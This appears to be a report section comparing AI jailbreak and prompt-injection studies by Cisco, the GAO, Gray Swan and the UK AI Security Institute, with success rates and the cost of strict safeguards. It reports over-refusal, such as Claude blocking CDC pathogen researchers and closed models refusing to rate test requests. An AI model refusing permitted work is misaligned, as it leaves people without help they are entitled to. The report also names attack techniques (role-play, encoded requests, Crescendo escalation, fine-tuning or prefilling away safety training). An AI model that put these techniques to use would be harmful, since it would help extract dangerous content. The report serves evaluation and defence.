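*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total across the models, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by changing approach. Success rates for the multi-turn attacks ranged from 8 per cent on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88 per cent on a version of Grok. The table gives results for five of the models, with some figures from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

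| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded nine times as often as single-prompt attacks. But all three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt ones. This may be because the two tests used different attacks. Many of the single-prompt failures came from a few techniques, such as impersonation and light paraphrasing, and the Amazon models may be unusually vulnerable to them.

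A setting can affect resistance to jailbreaks as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88 to 43 per cent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that reasoning is off by default.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters and system prompts of a finished product, so their figures mostly measure safety training. The requests included milder material, such as profanity and specialised advice. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* puts the 88 per cent in its headline as though it were the rate for biological weapons, but the figure matches the result of this general test. The same article reports a separate demonstration in which Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons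 from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits from the conclusion that models need outside protection.

### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested consumer products without telling the companies and published the results on 18 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT that spring. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid.

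All four systems resisted to some degree, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists their techniques, which included role-play, encoded requests, disguised purposes and Crescendo-style escalation. Researchers had published versions of all these by 2024.

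The GAO consulted experts and concluded that the plans were largely viable. But its investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, so the results don't show how much the chatbots would have helped a novice. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results couldn't be used to compare companies. It also withheld which system produced which plan.

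The tests are still useful evidence about account monitoring, because the companies didn't know that the users were investigators. IBTimes UK reports that one account was suspended only after the testing. Suspending an account this late can prevent further misuse, but the user already has the model's earlier answers.

### Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers newer models. Two of its tests measure how often a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. The rates were 1.4 per cent for chemical requests and 2.9 per cent for biological ones on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

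Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through public contests. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, averaging about 133 successes each, so the average success rate is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3 per cent on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If participants had spread their attempts evenly across the models, even GPT-6.1 Terra would have failed several hundred times.

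The company's test of indirect prompt injection suggests that a model can resist jailbreaks better than it resists hijacking. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 per cent. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, so whatever protected it there was less effective against injection. But the two scores measure different things, and one model isn't enough to establish how closely they are related. Nemotron did worst in both Gray Swan's injection test and its contest, as we'd expect if a developer had put little work into either defence.

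Repeated attempts also help hijackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan result in which a strong injection succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts were independent and every case were equally hard, the success rate after 100 attempts would have been about 99 per cent, so the cases must differ in difficulty, as they did with Best-of-N jailbreaking.

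In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, described universal jailbreaks for every system tested. For some models, the time the institute's experts needed to find one rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, an increase of about 40 times.

More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting jailbreaks. Capability scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the gains to investment in safeguards. Conley and Chang cite a compatible study that found resistance to fixed attacks tends to rise with general capability, while resistance to attackers who adapt mostly doesn't.

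### Passing one test and failing another

These tests differ in what the attacker may do and in how much has to go wrong before a model fails.

| Test | What the attacker does | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Sends fixed attacks | One attack works on at least 75 per cent of a domain's requests |
| Cisco, multi-turn | Changes approach during a conversation | Each successful attack raises the model's rate |
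| GAO | Tries whatever works for up to 12 hours | The answers help complete one usable plan |
| Gray Swan, weapons safeguards | Makes one attempt, with one or more turns | Each successful attempt raises the model's rate |

Suppose every attack on a model worked for the same half of the requests in each domain and failed for the rest. FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreaks, because no attack would reach 75 per cent, but the GAO's investigators would probably still get their plan within minutes.

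The systems also differed. The GAO tested Claude 4 models in the spring, while Claude Fable 5 passed FAR.AI's test in July, so the GAO's success in jailbreaking Claude doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result. The tests also don't cover the same subjects. A physical attack on the electrical grid, for instance, fits none of FAR.AI's five domains except perhaps explosives.

The most relevant test for someone choosing a system is the one that best simulates the attacker they expect. A company worried about casual misuse can learn a lot from a test with fixed attacks, but a government worried about a well-funded group needs to know how long the system can resist experts who adapt their attacks.

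### The price of strictness

A model that refused everything would come first in both FAR.AI's and Cisco's tests. Developers therefore also have to measure how their safeguards affect ordinary users.

Even low refusal rates affect many people. In a million ordinary requests, an increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 extra refusals, while a rate of 0.05 per cent means 500. These refusals also fall unevenly, because a virologist may ask about viruses all day while most users never do.

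The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Closed models also often refused when FAR.AI's researchers asked them to rate the quality of test requests, so the researchers used open-weight models instead. Anthropic accepted that more legitimate requests would be blocked when it widened Fable 5's safety margin after the suspension.

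Access limits can reduce this drawback if the provider relaxes its safeguards for researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. But this makes their accounts more valuable to thieves, and the Storm-2139 network relied on keys stolen from customers.

### Why open-weight models can't rely on the same layers

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of most of its defenses against jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't close the account of someone who misuses it. The developer can release a safer version later but can't withdraw the copies that people already have.

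That leaves the safety training, which users can remove by fine-tuning the model or bypass by writing the start of its answers. FAR.AI's research page *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* says that releasing any model that people can fine-tune means "simultaneously releasing its evil twin", equally capable but usable for any malicious purpose. For their leaderboard test, FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to draft many of the harmful requests and produce sample answers for the judge.

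Open-weight models have also done badly when testers left their safety training in place. In an earlier study of eight such models, Cisco found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. On Gray Swan's injection test, attackers hijacked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 64.7 per cent of cases, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. However, the closed Grok 4.1 Fast did almost as badly in Cisco's later test as the worst open-weight model in the earlier one, so keeping the weights secret doesn't make a model safe unless the provider also builds the other layers of defence.

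An operator can add classifiers, permission limits and monitoring to an open-weight model that it hosts for customers. These safeguards can protect the model well against hijacking, because the operator controls the system and wants to keep outsiders from taking it over. They also help against customers who try to jailbreak the service, but they do nothing when the person running the model wants the forbidden content.
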